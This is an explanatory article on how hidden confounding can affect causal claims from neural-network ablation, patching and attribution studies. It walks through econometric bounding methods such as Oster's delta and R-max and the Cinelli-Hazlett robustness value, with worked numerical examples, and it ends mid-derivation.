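# Bounding confounding in causal claims from ablation and attribution studies of neural networks

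## What ablation and attribution studies measure, and what confounding means

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. Its findings are typically causal claims that a particular part of the network produces a particular behaviour. Researchers support these claims mainly with ablation and attribution studies. In an ablation study, they disable the part and measure how the behaviour changes. In an attribution study, they leave the network unchanged and compute a score that assigns the part a share of the credit for the output.

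Confounding is a much older concern from statistics. It occurs when two things are correlated because a third affects both, and a researcher who overlooks the third will mistake the correlation for an effect. Economists and epidemiologists often cannot run the experiment they need. For example, they cannot assign people to smoke for thirty years. They have therefore developed methods for bounding the error, which means calculating how large it could be under stated assumptions about what they failed to measure. Experiments on neural networks are easier to run. Whether bounding methods are useful for them depends on what an interpretability study measures and which of its claims a hidden common cause could invalidate.

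### Components and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack as a set of parts that all add to one running sum, the residual stream. At each token position, the sum starts as the token's own vector. Each layer reads from the stream by taking a linear projection of the current sum, computes a result from that projection, and writes to the stream by adding the result to the sum. After the last layer, the network converts the final sum into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

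The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron) transform the information at each position separately. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that its output equals the sum of what the heads produce one by one. If the stream entering attention layer *i* is x_i, and the heads of that layer compute h_i1, h_i2 and so on, the stream leaving it is

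x_i + h_i1(x_i) + h_i2(x_i) + …

Because the terms are added together, a researcher can remove one head's term and leave the others in place, so it makes sense to speak of that head's contribution. But later layers compute nonlinear functions of the sum, so removing one term also changes what those layers add.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can change separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a learned feature (a direction in the space of activations that a second, smaller model has identified). A component's activation is the set of values it produces on a given input. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat components as the nodes of a graph, and the choice of nodes determines how fine-grained the explanation will be. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers use as a standard test case, has 144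 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion nodes in the model Chinchilla 70B when each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt is a separate node.

### Ablation, patching and attribution scores

This section uses one example sentence to explain all the techniques. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studhow GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The paper's main measure is the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. It averages 3.56 over sentences of this type, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

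Suppose a researcher suspects that one head supplies the name Mary. To test this by ablation, the researcher replaces the head's output with an uninformative value and measures the change in the logit difference. Three kinds of replacement value are common.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later parts of the network may depend on the head's average output as if it were a constant.

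Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps whatever is the same across the set and loses whatever varies, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". If they had averaged over ordinary task sentences, the mean would still have contained the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the model must work out to do the task. They also averaged within each sentence template separately, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

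Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, drawn at random. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) traces the popularity of resample ablation to causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis by swapping in activations from inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true.

Activation patching also copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, but here the researcher chooses the second input deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the sentence above and "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. The researcher runs the network on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the other, replaces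 the chosen head's activation with the saved one, and measures how much the logits change. Copying from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the head is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the head is sufficient to restore it, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two results can differ.

Papers use the terms "ablation" and "patching" inconsistently. Heimersheim and Nanda list resample ablation as another name for patching, while *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interventions in networks, reserves "activation patch" for copying activations between inputs and puts ablation under a separate heading. The useful distinction is purpose. Researchers ablate a component to destroy the information in it, and patch it to replace that information with specific other information.

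Every ablation or patch costs a fresh run of the network, which becomes prohibitive with billions of candidates. An attribution score avoids the cost: it credits a component with part of the output using only activations or gradients, and nobody carries out the intervention. A simple one is the dot product of a head's output with the vector that the network uses to score the name Mary, which gives the head's direct push towards that name. Attribution patching is more ambitious, because it tries to predict what a patch would do. Write *a* for the component's activation on the original prompt, *a* + δ for its activation on the altered one, and M for the metric as a function of the activation. Then

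true patching effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

attribution-patching estimate: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) measures how fast the metric changes as each number in *a* changes slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from *a* to *a* + δ. According to Kramár and colleagues, scoring every component for a pair of prompts then takes two forward runs and one backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error of the score as Δ − Δ̂. The score is a prediction of an experiment's result, so running the experiment can show that it is wrong.

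### Cause and estimand

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) observes that when interpretability researchers call their methods causal, they usually mean that they use counterfactual interventions. They change something inside the network and compare the result with what happens without the change. Statisticians use the word in much the same way, saying that A causes Y if setting A to a different value would change Y.

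Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, compares two ways of writing down causal questions, using the example of how taking an aspirin would affect my headache. In the potential-outcomes notation, Y₁ is the state of my headache an hour from now if I take the aspirin, and Y₀ is its state if I don't. The effect on me is Y₁ − Y₀, which nobody can observe because I can't both take the aspirin and not take it. But a randomised trial can estimate the average effect over many people, E(Y₁) − E(Y₀).

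The second notation comes from causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. In this notation, do(A = a) means setting A to the value *a* from outside. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) explains this as cutting every arrow that points into A, so that nothing else influences A. The notation distinguishes E(Y | A = 1), the average outcome among cases where A happens to be 1, from E(Y | do(A = 1)), the average outcome when somebody sets A to 1.

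With a neural network, unlike with the aspirin, a researcher can observe both potential outcomes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) models a network as a deterministic causal system, in which the input and the intervention determine everything else. A researcher can therefore run the sentence about Mary and John with the head intact, run it again with the head zeroed, and subtract one result from the other. Kramár and colleagues define the effect of a patch the same way, as the metric under do(component ← its value on the other prompt) minus the metric without the patch. The journal version of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure and manipulate "with perfect precision and accuracy".

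Researchers are seldom interested in an effect on just one sentence, however. The estimand is the exact causal quantity that a study sets out to measure. For Asiaee, it is an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions (the rule for choosing what to change and to what value), both of which the researcher must declare. An estimand for the running example might be the mean fall in logit difference, over sentences from 15 given templates, when the head's output is replaced by its average over three-name sentences. Changing any part of that description may change the result, so two papers can report different effects of ablating the same head and both be right. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* names the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that studies often leave implicit.

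### Confounders, outside a network and inside one

In another version of the aspirin example, there is a survey instead of a trial. Of 200 people with headaches, half have mild ones and half have severe ones. An hour later, they report whether they still have a headache. The numbers are invented.

| | Took aspirin | Took none |
|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Severe headache | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
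| Everyone | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

In the bottom row, aspirin looks harmful because people who took it are 14 percentage points more likely to still be in pain. Within each of the other rows, they are 10 points less likely to still be in pain. The direction reverses because people with severe pain are more likely to take aspirin, and severe pain also lasts longer. Severity is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome, and it would make the two correlate even if aspirin did nothing.

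The definition of a confounder is not fully settled. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, note that the traditional definition, a variable that precedes the exposure and correlates with both exposure and outcome, includes some variables that introduce bias where there was none when they are controlled for. They instead begin by defining when an effect is unconfounded. The effect of A on Y is unconfounded given a set of variables S if, among cases with the same values of S, the value of A is independent of the potential outcomes. Averaging the differences within these groups, weighted by group size, then gives the causal effect, which is −10 points in the survey.

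"When that holds" is an identification assumption, a condition that must be true for the data to determine the estimand. In the survey, severity must be the only common cause. If people who take aspirin also tend to lie down in a dark room, the −10 is also wrong, and the table would not show it. VanderWeele and Shpitser point out that researchers generally cannot test for confounding without experimental data or strong assumptions. We must also assume that one person's aspirin has no effect on another person's headache.

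The same thing can happen inside a network. Take two heads in the same layer, A and B, and a set of sentences that all begin "When Mary and John went to the store". In half of them the second clause repeats John, and in the other half it introduces somebody new. Let each head output 1 if the clause repeats John and 0 if it does not. Head B's output raises Mary's logit over John's by 2. Head A writes into a part of the residual stream that no later component reads, which is possible because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, each head works in a small subspace of the stream and two heads can easily write to separate ones. Now record A's activity and the logit difference Y:

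E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0) = 2

E(Y | do(A = 1)) − E(Y | do(A = 0)) = 0

If the input drives attention heads A and B but only B affects the output, A's activity can still correlate with the output. Someone who only observes A may well conclude that it identifies the indirect object. Ablating A would show that it doesn't affect the output.

Researchers can record every activation in a network, whereas nobody conducting the survey asked whether the room was dark, and it is now too late to find out. A confounder in a network stays unmeasured only because the researcher has not thought to include it, or because it is a property of the input (such as "the clause repeats a name") that becomes a variable only when somebody labels the sentences.

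### Four claims that are easy to run together

A paper that says "this head does indirect object identification" may be making any of these claims, or all of them:

- The head's activity correlates with the behaviour.
- Changing the head changes the behaviour.
- The head does so by carrying a particular concept, such as the name of the person who receives the drink.
- The same is true of other inputs, or of other models.

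A correlation can accurately describe the data even when an unmeasured common cause produces it, but reading it as an effect can then be a mistake. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about which evidence supports which interpretability claim, uses the example of refusal. If a layer's activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. Earlier layers might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal, which is the same pattern as with heads A and B.

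When the claim that changing the head changes the behaviour comes from an ablation or a patch, a common cause cannot create a spurious effect. The experimenter, rather than the input, determines the head's output, and both runs use the same input. This protection covers only the inputs and the replacement value that the experimenter used. Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, list three identification assumptions behind activation patching: that the components under study account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not switch on a dormant parallel circuit, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. None of these assumptions is about a common cause, so all three could fail and a bound on confounding would not reflect it. Attribution-patching scores are also free of confounding by a common cause, since their error comes from assuming a constant slope.

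Confounding becomes a problem again with the third claim, because of the choice of prompts. In the patch from "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the indirect object differs from the original sentence in two ways: it has changed from Mary to John, and it has moved from first place to second. If the patch flips the answer, the head may carry the name or it may carry the position. The experimenter's choice of prompt determined both, so it is a common cause that confounds the result, and even a perfectly run experiment with this prompt cannot separate the two explanations. A different prompt can separate them. In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the indirect object is again John but is in first place, as in the original, so a head that carries only the position would pass on the same information as before. Heimersheim and Nanda give a table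 of such variations for this reason. Joshi and colleagues describe a general form of the problem: if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method that learns from those changes will separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature. An unmeasured common cause can therefore undermine a researcher's label for a component even when the measured effect of changing that component is beyond doubt.

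Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results do not show how a model behaves outside the prompts in the experiment. An effect can be real in one set of sentences and absent in another because a variable that differs between the sets switches it on or off. Such a variable changes the size of a real effect rather than creating a false one. Similarly, a drug trial on adults provides little evidence about children, even if the trial has no confounding.

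### Bounding a bias without removing it

Suppose the headache survey had never asked about severity. The raw difference of +14 points is the true effect plus a bias. In this example, the bias is the gap between the two groups in their share of severe cases (80% against 20%, or 0.6) multiplied by the amount that severity raises the chance of a lasting headache (40 points). The bias is therefore 24 points, and subtracting it from 14 gives the true effect of −10. Without data on severity, nobody can do this subtraction, but a researcher might still be willing to put limits on the two factors. If the groups differ by at most 0.7 in their share of severe cases, and severity matters by at most 50 points, the bias is at most 35 points in either direction, and the effect lies between −21 and +49. These limits don't remove the confounding or improve the estimate, but they show how wrong it might be,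 which in this case is enough to leave even the sign of the effect uncertain. Economists call an estimand partially identified when data and assumptions together narrow it to a range rather than a single value. The range is only as reliable as the limits. Someone who had assumed limits of 0.2 and 30 points would have got a range from +8 to +20 and wrongly concluded that aspirin prolongs headaches. Some methods infer the limits from how much the measured variables mattered, while others leave them open and report how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for the whole estimate.

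## How coefficient-stability bounds work

Economists often defend a causal estimate by adding control variables to a regression and checking whether the estimate moves. If it hardly moves, they argue that the variables they couldn't measure would not have moved it much either. Coefficient-stability bounds turn this argument into a range for the effect by scaling the change from the measured controls according to an assumption about the unmeasured ones. The main inputs are four numbers that most regression tables already report. Interpretability researchers could easily produce the same four by regressing the logit difference on one head's activity and then adding the activity of other heads as controls. The resulting range would be meaningful only under certain assumptions, which are easy to miss in the formula.

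### The omitted variable bias formula

A linear regression of an outcome Y on a supposed cause X finds the straight line that predicts Y from X with the smallest total squared error. The coefficient on X is the slope of that line, and R-squared is the share of the variance in Y that the line accounts for. When the regression includes controls, the coefficient on X is the difference in predicted Y between cases that are one unit apart in X and have the same values of the controls.

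Suppose that one other variable, W, also affects the outcome:

Y = βX + γW + e

Here β is the effect of X, γ is the effect of W, and e is everything else, which we assume to be uncorrelated with both. A researcher who leaves W out gets the slope cov(X, Y) / var(X), the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Substituting the equation for Y gives

cov(X, Y) / var(X) = β + γ × cov(X, W) / var(X)

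The last term is the omitted variable bias. It is the effect of W on the outcome, γ, times the slope from regressing W on X, which is how much W differs, on average, between cases one unit apart in X. If either factor is zero, there is no bias. In the headache survey, γ was 0.40 and the slope was 0.60, which gave the bias of 24 points.

Most studies already include some controls, and the worry is about what is still missing. With controls in the regression, only the part of X that the controls fail to predict contributes to the coefficient. If X̃ is that leftover part, and W₂ is a missing variable with effect γ₂, the bias is

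γ₂ × cov(X̃, W₂) / var(X̃)

If the controls predict X almost perfectly, var(X̃) is tiny, and even a weak hidden variable can produce a large bias. Adding controls therefore does not always reduce the bias.

We can't compute this bias directly because both γ₂ and the covariance involve an unmeasured variable. Coefficient-stability methods therefore assume that the hidden variables resemble the measured ones in a specific way.

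### Why a stable coefficient is weak evidence on its own

Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, constructs an example in which education has no effect on wages. Ability has two unrelated parts, one with a variance of 10 across people and the other with a variance of 0.1. Both parts raise wages and are correlated with education.

| Control in the regression | Coefficient on education | R-squared |
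|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.004 |
| High-variance part of ability | 0.002 | 0.990 |
| Low-variance part of ability | 0.200 | 0.013 |

A researcher who measured only the low-variance part of ability would see the coefficient move by about 1% and might well conclude that education raises wages. But the last column shows that this control explains almost nothing about wages. That is why the coefficient barely moved, so its stability is no evidence about the other part of ability.

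Oster's remedy is to scale the change in the coefficient by the change in R-squared. Economists rarely did this. She collected 76 results from 27 well-cited papers that appealed to coefficient stability, and only two of the papers mentioned how much of the variation in the outcome their controls explained.

### Delta and R-max

Altonji, Elder and Taber introduced the formal method in *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables* (2005), a paper on the effectiveness of Catholic schools. Economists use "selection" for the relationship between the supposed cause and other variables, as when people with severe headaches select themselves into taking aspirin. Altonji, Elder and Taber proposed using selection on measured variables to learn about selection on unmeasured ones. Their test calculates how strong selection on unmeasured variables would have to be, relative to selection on measured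 ones, to account for the whole estimate if the true effect were zero. Oster extended the test to also produce an adjusted estimate of the effect.

The manuscript of her paper, Oster (2016), sets out the model:

Y = βX + W₁ + W₂ + ε

W₁ is now an index of all the measured controls, each weighted by its effect on Y, and W₂ is the same kind of index for the unmeasured variables. The last term, ε, is noise unrelated to anything else on the right-hand side. The proportional-selection assumption then connects the two indices:

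cov(X, W₂) / var(W₂) = δ × cov(X, W₁) / var(W₁)

Each fraction is the slope from regressing X on one of the indices. Delta (δ) is therefore the strength of selection on unmeasured variables relative to selection on measured ones. When delta is 1, a one-unit difference in the hidden index goes with the same difference in X as a one-unit difference in the measured index. Oster notes that some value of delta always satisfies this equation. A researcher makes an assumption only by claiming to know delta or an upper limit on it.

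Calculating the bias requires R-max as well as delta, because delta doesn't specify how much the hidden index varies. R-max is the R-squared that the regression would reach if it included every relevant variable, measured or not. If the regression with controls has an R-squared of 0.50 and R-max is 0.65, the hidden variables can add only 0.15.

Write β₀ and R₀ for the coefficient and R-squared without controls, and β̃ and R̃ for the same quantities with controls. The formula is easiest to derive when the two indices predict only a little of X. Adding the measured controls then changes the coefficient by about cov(X, W₁) / var(X), and the bias that remains is about cov(X, W₂) / var(X). By the proportional-selection equation, the remaining bias is the observed change multiplied by δ × var(W₂) / var(W₁). The ratio of variances is roughly the ratio of what each index adds to R-squared. Subtracting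 the remaining bias from β̃ gives the adjusted coefficient:

β* ≈ β̃ − δ × (β₀ − β̃) × (R_max − R̃) / (R̃ − R₀)

In the wage example, the low-variance control changes the coefficient by only 0.002, but the R-squared still to be explained is about 100 times what that control added. Multiplying the two gives a remaining bias of 0.200, and subtracting that from the controlled coefficient gives the true effect of zero.

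Oster proves that the formula is exact in large samples if delta equals 1 and the controls' relative weights in predicting X match their relative effects on Y. For example, a control with twice the effect of another on wages must also have twice the weight in predicting education. With a single control, the second condition holds automatically because there are no proportions to compare. With several, Oster considers it very unlikely to hold except in pathological cases. She recommends the formula as a quick check on published tables. For a study's own estimate, she derives a cubic equation in the bias that also uses the variances of X, Y and X̃ and may have up to three solutions.

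### A worked example

In a regression with one control and invented numbers, adding the control lowers the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises R-squared from 0.30 to 0.50, a change of 0.20 in each.

Oster suggests setting R-max to 1.3 times the R-squared with controls, which here gives 1.3 × 0.50 = 0.65. The hidden variables could then add 0.15 to R-squared, or 0.75 times what the control added. If delta is 1, including them would lower the coefficient by 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, from 0.60 to 0.45. If R-max is 1 instead, they could add 0.50, or 2.5 times what the control added, and the adjusted coefficient would be 0.60 − 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

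Researchers also solve for the delta at which the effect would be zero. The simple formula gives 0.60 / 0.15 = 4.0 with the lower R-max and 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 with the higher one. These values are approximations, even with a single control, because the formula is exact only when delta is 1. The exact equation gives smaller values.

| | R-max 0.65 | R-max 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted coefficient if delta is 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
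| Delta that removes the effect, simple formula | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Delta that removes the effect, exact equation | 2.48 | 1.15 |

The simple formula overstates the robustness of this result because it treats the bias as proportional to delta, and here the bias grows faster than that. It gives a delta of 4.0, which implies that selection on hidden variables must be four times as strong as selection on the measured control to reduce the estimate to zero. The correct figure is about 2.5. The choice of R-max matters even more, since with the same data the estimate looks secure at 0.65 but barely survives at 1.

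### Choosing the two numbers

The data cannot determine delta or R-max, so the bound depends on the arguments for particular values.

Altonji, Elder and Taber reasoned that delta would be 1 if the measured variables were a random sample of all the relevant ones. Oster treats 1 as an upper limit because, she argues, researchers usually collect the controls they expect to matter most, so what they leave out should matter less. She also assumes the hidden index excludes anything the measured controls already capture. Her lower limit is 0, which assumes that hidden variables bias the coefficient in the same direction as the measured ones. If they bias it in the opposite direction, the true effect lies outside the range.

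Altonji, Elder and Taber set R-max to 1. Oster thinks this is too strict for many economic datasets, because errors in measuring the outcome, and later events that also affect it, limit how much any regression could explain. A deterministic network has no such noise, so its R-max is 1. Oster's factor of 1.3 comes from randomised studies in leading economics journals. Randomisation rules out confounding, so most of those results should survive a reasonable standard, and she chose 1.3 so that at least 90% of them would. About 45% of the non-randomised results in her sample survive the same standard. This is a sensible way to choose a convention for economics papers, but it gives no reason to use 1.3 for other kinds of data.

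In one of her two tests of the method, Oster built a dataset from an American survey of wages and family background and fixed the true return to a year of education at 0.087. She then hid different subsets of eight background variables and tried to recover the return from the rest. Delta averaged 0.545 and fell between 0 and 1 in 86% of cases. The method's range contained the true value 89% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary confidence interval from the regression with controls. In almost all the cases with a delta above 1, the hidden variables included the mother's or father's education, which a researcher would normally try to measure first. These results are encouraging, but the hidden variables came from the same short list of background characteristics as the measured ones, so the test can't show how well the method works when the missing variable is of a different kind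 from anything measured.

Her other test used five relationships between mothers' behaviour, birth weight and children's IQ. Outside evidence, including randomised trials, supports two of them: babies born early and underweight later have lower IQ scores, and smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight. It doesn't support the other three, which are effects of breastfeeding on IQ and of occasional drinking on IQ and on birth weight. All five were statistically significant in ordinary regressions with controls. With delta at 1 and R-max taken from the similarity between siblings (0.61 for IQ and 0.53 for birth weight), the range excluded zero only for the two relationships with outside support. With R-max at 1, the range would have included zero for all five. The test covered only five cases, and its good result depended on having sibling data to calibrate R-max.

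### What has to be true

A researcher who reports one of these ranges relies on all of the following:

- The outcome is a linear function of the cause, the controls and the hidden variables.
- The cause has the same effect in every case.
- The hidden variables are uncorrelated with every control in the regression. Economists call this the exogenous-controls assumption.
- The controls are informative: they are related to the cause, and they explain a real share of the outcome. If they add almost nothing to R-squared, the formula divides by a number close to zero.
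- Delta and R-max lie within the limits that the researcher chose.
- A regression that included the hidden variables would give the causal effect. If the outcome also influences the supposed cause, for example, adjusting for hidden variables will not help.

Oster shows that adding controls can raise R-squared and leave the coefficient unchanged while a large bias remains. The simple formula would then give a bias of zero. The risk of this error is greatest when the hidden index varies a lot and the controls' relative importance for X differs greatly from their relative importance for Y.

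A different problem arises when the constant-effect assumption fails. Researchers who expect an effect to vary usually add an interaction term, the product of the cause and the variable they think changes its effect. Feigenberg, Ost and Qureshi (2025), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Interacted Models*, point out that such models can have omitted variable bias even when the researcher has all the necessary variables but has not included them. They re-examined 205 estimates from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review*, and in about 60% of the papers the omission changed most of the estimates. A coefficient-stability bound has no separate parameter for this error. This matters for transformers because later layers compute nonlinear functions of earlier layers' outputs, so the effect of one head can depend on the other heads.

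### When hidden variables are related to the controls

The exogenous-controls assumption is hard to defend in most applications. In a regression of wages on education, ability is the usual missing variable and parents' education is a typical control. To apply Oster's method, a researcher must assume that ability is uncorrelated with parents' education. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, call such assumptions strong and implausible. Researchers normally hope for the weaker condition that the cause is unrelated to the missing variables once they have adjusted for the controls.

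Oster anticipated the objection. She splits the hidden index into a part that the controls can predict and a part that they cannot. The predictable part joins the measured index, and the leftover part becomes the new hidden index, which is uncorrelated with the controls by construction. The derivation then works as before, with delta redefined to compare the two new indices.

Diegert and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the interpretation. The redefined measured index contains some of the hidden variable's own effect on the outcome, so delta no longer compares the measured variables with the hidden one. They show that 1 is then no longer a natural reference point, and that the redefinition can change whether a result counts as robust. This is a serious drawback, since delta's main attraction is that readers can take 1 to mean "equally important".

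Their own method starts from a regression that predicts X from the measured and hidden variables together, with coefficients π₁ and π₂. (W₁ and W₂ here are the variables themselves, without the outcome weights.) The researcher sets a limit r on the ratio of the two contributions:

standard deviation of π₂W₂ ≤ r × standard deviation of π₁W₁

With r at 0.5, the hidden variables contribute at most half as much to the variation in X as the controls do. The range for the effect follows from r alone, so the researcher doesn't need to choose R-max. The hidden variables can have any correlation with the controls, but this makes the range wider. To narrow it, the researcher can assume a limit on how well the controls predict the hidden variables, or on how much the hidden variables matter to the outcome compared with the controls. Setting the predictability to zero restores the exogenous-controls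 assumption.

Diegert and colleagues applied this to a 2020 study by Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, which linked life on the historical American frontier to individualism and opposition to government intervention today. Bazzi and colleagues had relied heavily on Oster's method to argue that omitted variables were unimportant. When Diegert and colleagues allowed the controls to be related to the omitted variables, the findings from questionnaires were no longer robust, but those from elections and property taxes still were.

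In *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, the same three economists (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2025) ask how to choose between measures of this kind. They collect eleven ratios that economists and statisticians have defined for comparing hidden variables with measured ones, including both versions of delta and the R-squared ratios that accompany robustness values, another way to bound the same bias. In their test, a researcher observes a random half of a long list of relevant variables. A measure of relative importance should then be close to 1, and closer as the list grows. They prove that the most widely used measure fails this test and that several alternatives pass. They acknowledge that researchers don't choose controls at random, but a measure that fails in this simple case is hard to trust in more complicated ones.

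### Reversing a sign can take less than removing an effect

Researchers who report the delta at which an effect would be zero often want to reassure readers that the effect is positive. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, *American Economic Review*, July 2026) proves that a smaller delta may be enough to make the effect negative, so the reported delta can't provide this reassurance.

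The effect can change sign without passing through zero because the exact equation can have several solutions, and new ones can appear far from the old. In the worked example with R-max at 0.65, a delta of exactly 1 gives one solution, 0.45. A delta of 1.1 gives two, 0.43 and −22.6, and both fit the data and the assumptions equally well. The effect can therefore be negative at any delta just above 1, although it takes a delta of 2.48 to make it exactly zero.

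The strange solutions appear near 1 because very large effects require a delta close to 1. If the true effect were −22.6, raising X by one standard deviation would lower Y by about 15 standard deviations. Y varies far less than that, so the control and the hidden variables together would have to cancel nearly all of the effect. Each would have to follow its own part of X very closely, which makes the two slopes in the definition of delta almost equal. Masten and Poirier prove that, whenever the controls change the coefficient at all, the delta needed to reverse its sign is never above 1. Researchers commonly treat 1 as the cut-off for a robust result, so in all such cases the sign fails to count as robust.

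An effect of −22.6 may seem implausible, and Oster says that researchers can pick the solution closest to the coefficient with controls if they are willing to assume that the bias is fairly small. Masten and Poirier agree that solutions with a large bias may be unreasonable, but they want researchers to state the assumption that excludes them. They suggest capping the bias at a multiple of the coefficient with controls. In the worked example, a cap of 10 times the coefficient raises the sign-reversing delta from 1 to 1.38, and a cap of 3 times raises it to 2.07. A cap smaller than the coefficient would rule out a change of sign by assumption.

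Some published findings are robust only with the cap. In a 2020 paper by Squicciarini, a delta of 9.10 would remove the effect on the share of industrial workers, but a delta of only 0.998 would reverse it. If the bias is at most 3 times the coefficient, reversing the effect takes a delta of 3.45, so the paper's claim of robustness stands. The cap helps less with a 2017 study by Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, which found that more people joined the Nazi party in German cities with more clubs and associations. In one version of that analysis, a delta of 32 in absolute value would remove the effect, but 0.586 would reverse it. The reversed effect is about the same size as the original estimate, so only a very tight cap could exclude it.

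Masten and Poirier examined 58 applications from six economics journals. In more than half, readers could interpret the published kind of delta as protection against a sign change only if they already knew the sign.

### How economists have used the method

Masten and Poirier also surveyed papers that cite Oster and appeared in five leading economics journals from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 31 used the method or appealed to it, which makes it more common in those journals than two-stage least squares, a standard technique for dealing with confounding.

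| What the paper reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only the delta that would remove the effect | 12 |
| Only an adjusted coefficient | 11 |
| Both | 2 |
| An informal discussion of stability, with no calculation | 6 |

Few of these papers showed how much their conclusions depended on the values they assumed for delta and R-max. Of the 14 that reported a delta, three tried more than one R-max, and one of the 14 plotted delta over every possible R-max. Of the 13 that reported an adjusted coefficient, 11 used a single delta and seven used a single R-max. The papers usually set R-max to 1, which gave 0.10 in the worked example, or to 1.3 times the R-squared with controls, which gave 0.45.

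Most of the papers with adjusted coefficients used Oster's simple formula, and none of those discussed whether their controls met the proportionality condition that makes it exact. Masten and Poirier's recalculation of results from a 2020 paper by Gregg shows how much the condition can matter. One estimated effect on productivity in that paper was 0.015 with controls. With delta at 1, the simple formula adjusts this to −0.141, while the exact equation, applied to the same data, has two solutions, −0.876 and 24.3.

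## Other ways to bound hidden confounding

Much of the difficulty with coefficient-stability bounds is in choosing delta, because few researchers know from experience what value is reasonable. Other methods replace delta with quantities that are easier to argue about, such as the share of variation a hidden variable could explain or how much it could change a person's odds of treatment. Some of these methods also work for outcomes and effects that linear regression handles badly.

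### Partial R-squared and the robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett published one such method in 2020, and Cinelli's dissertation, *Transparent and Robust Causal Inferences in the Social and Health Sciences* (Kulnig Cinelli, 2021), explains it at length. The method starts from the usual omitted variable bias formula, which multiplies the hidden variable's effect on the outcome by the slope from regressing the hidden variable on the cause. Both factors depend on the hidden variable's units. If the variable is a score for political attitudes, doubling the scale halves the first factor and doubles the second, so it is hard to say whether either number is large.

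Cinelli and Hazlett express both relationships as a partial R-squared instead. This is the share of the still unexplained variation that a variable would explain if the researcher added it to the regression. Let R²_X be the share of the variation in the cause, left over after the controls, that the hidden variable would explain. Let R²_Y be the share of the variation in the outcome, left over after the cause and the controls, that it would explain. Then

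|bias| = SE × √( df × R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X) )

SE is the standard error of the coefficient, and df is the regression's degrees of freedom (the number of cases minus the number of coefficients). Regression software reports both, so a reader can check a published result without the data.

Suppose a researcher regresses the logit difference on one attention head's activity, with other heads as controls, and gets a coefficient of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05 and 900 degrees of freedom. The numbers are invented. The t-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error, is 10. This is how various hidden variables would change the coefficient if they had inflated it:

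| R²_X | R²_Y | Bias | Adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| 28.2% | 28.2% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The last row gives the robustness value, which is the strength a hidden variable needs if it is equally related to the cause and the outcome and just removes the effect. Write f² for t²/df, which is 100/900 or 0.111. The bias equals the whole estimate when R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X) = f². Setting both shares equal to RV gives RV² / (1 − RV) = f², and solving for RV gives

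RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) = ½ × (0.676 − 0.111) ≈ 0.28

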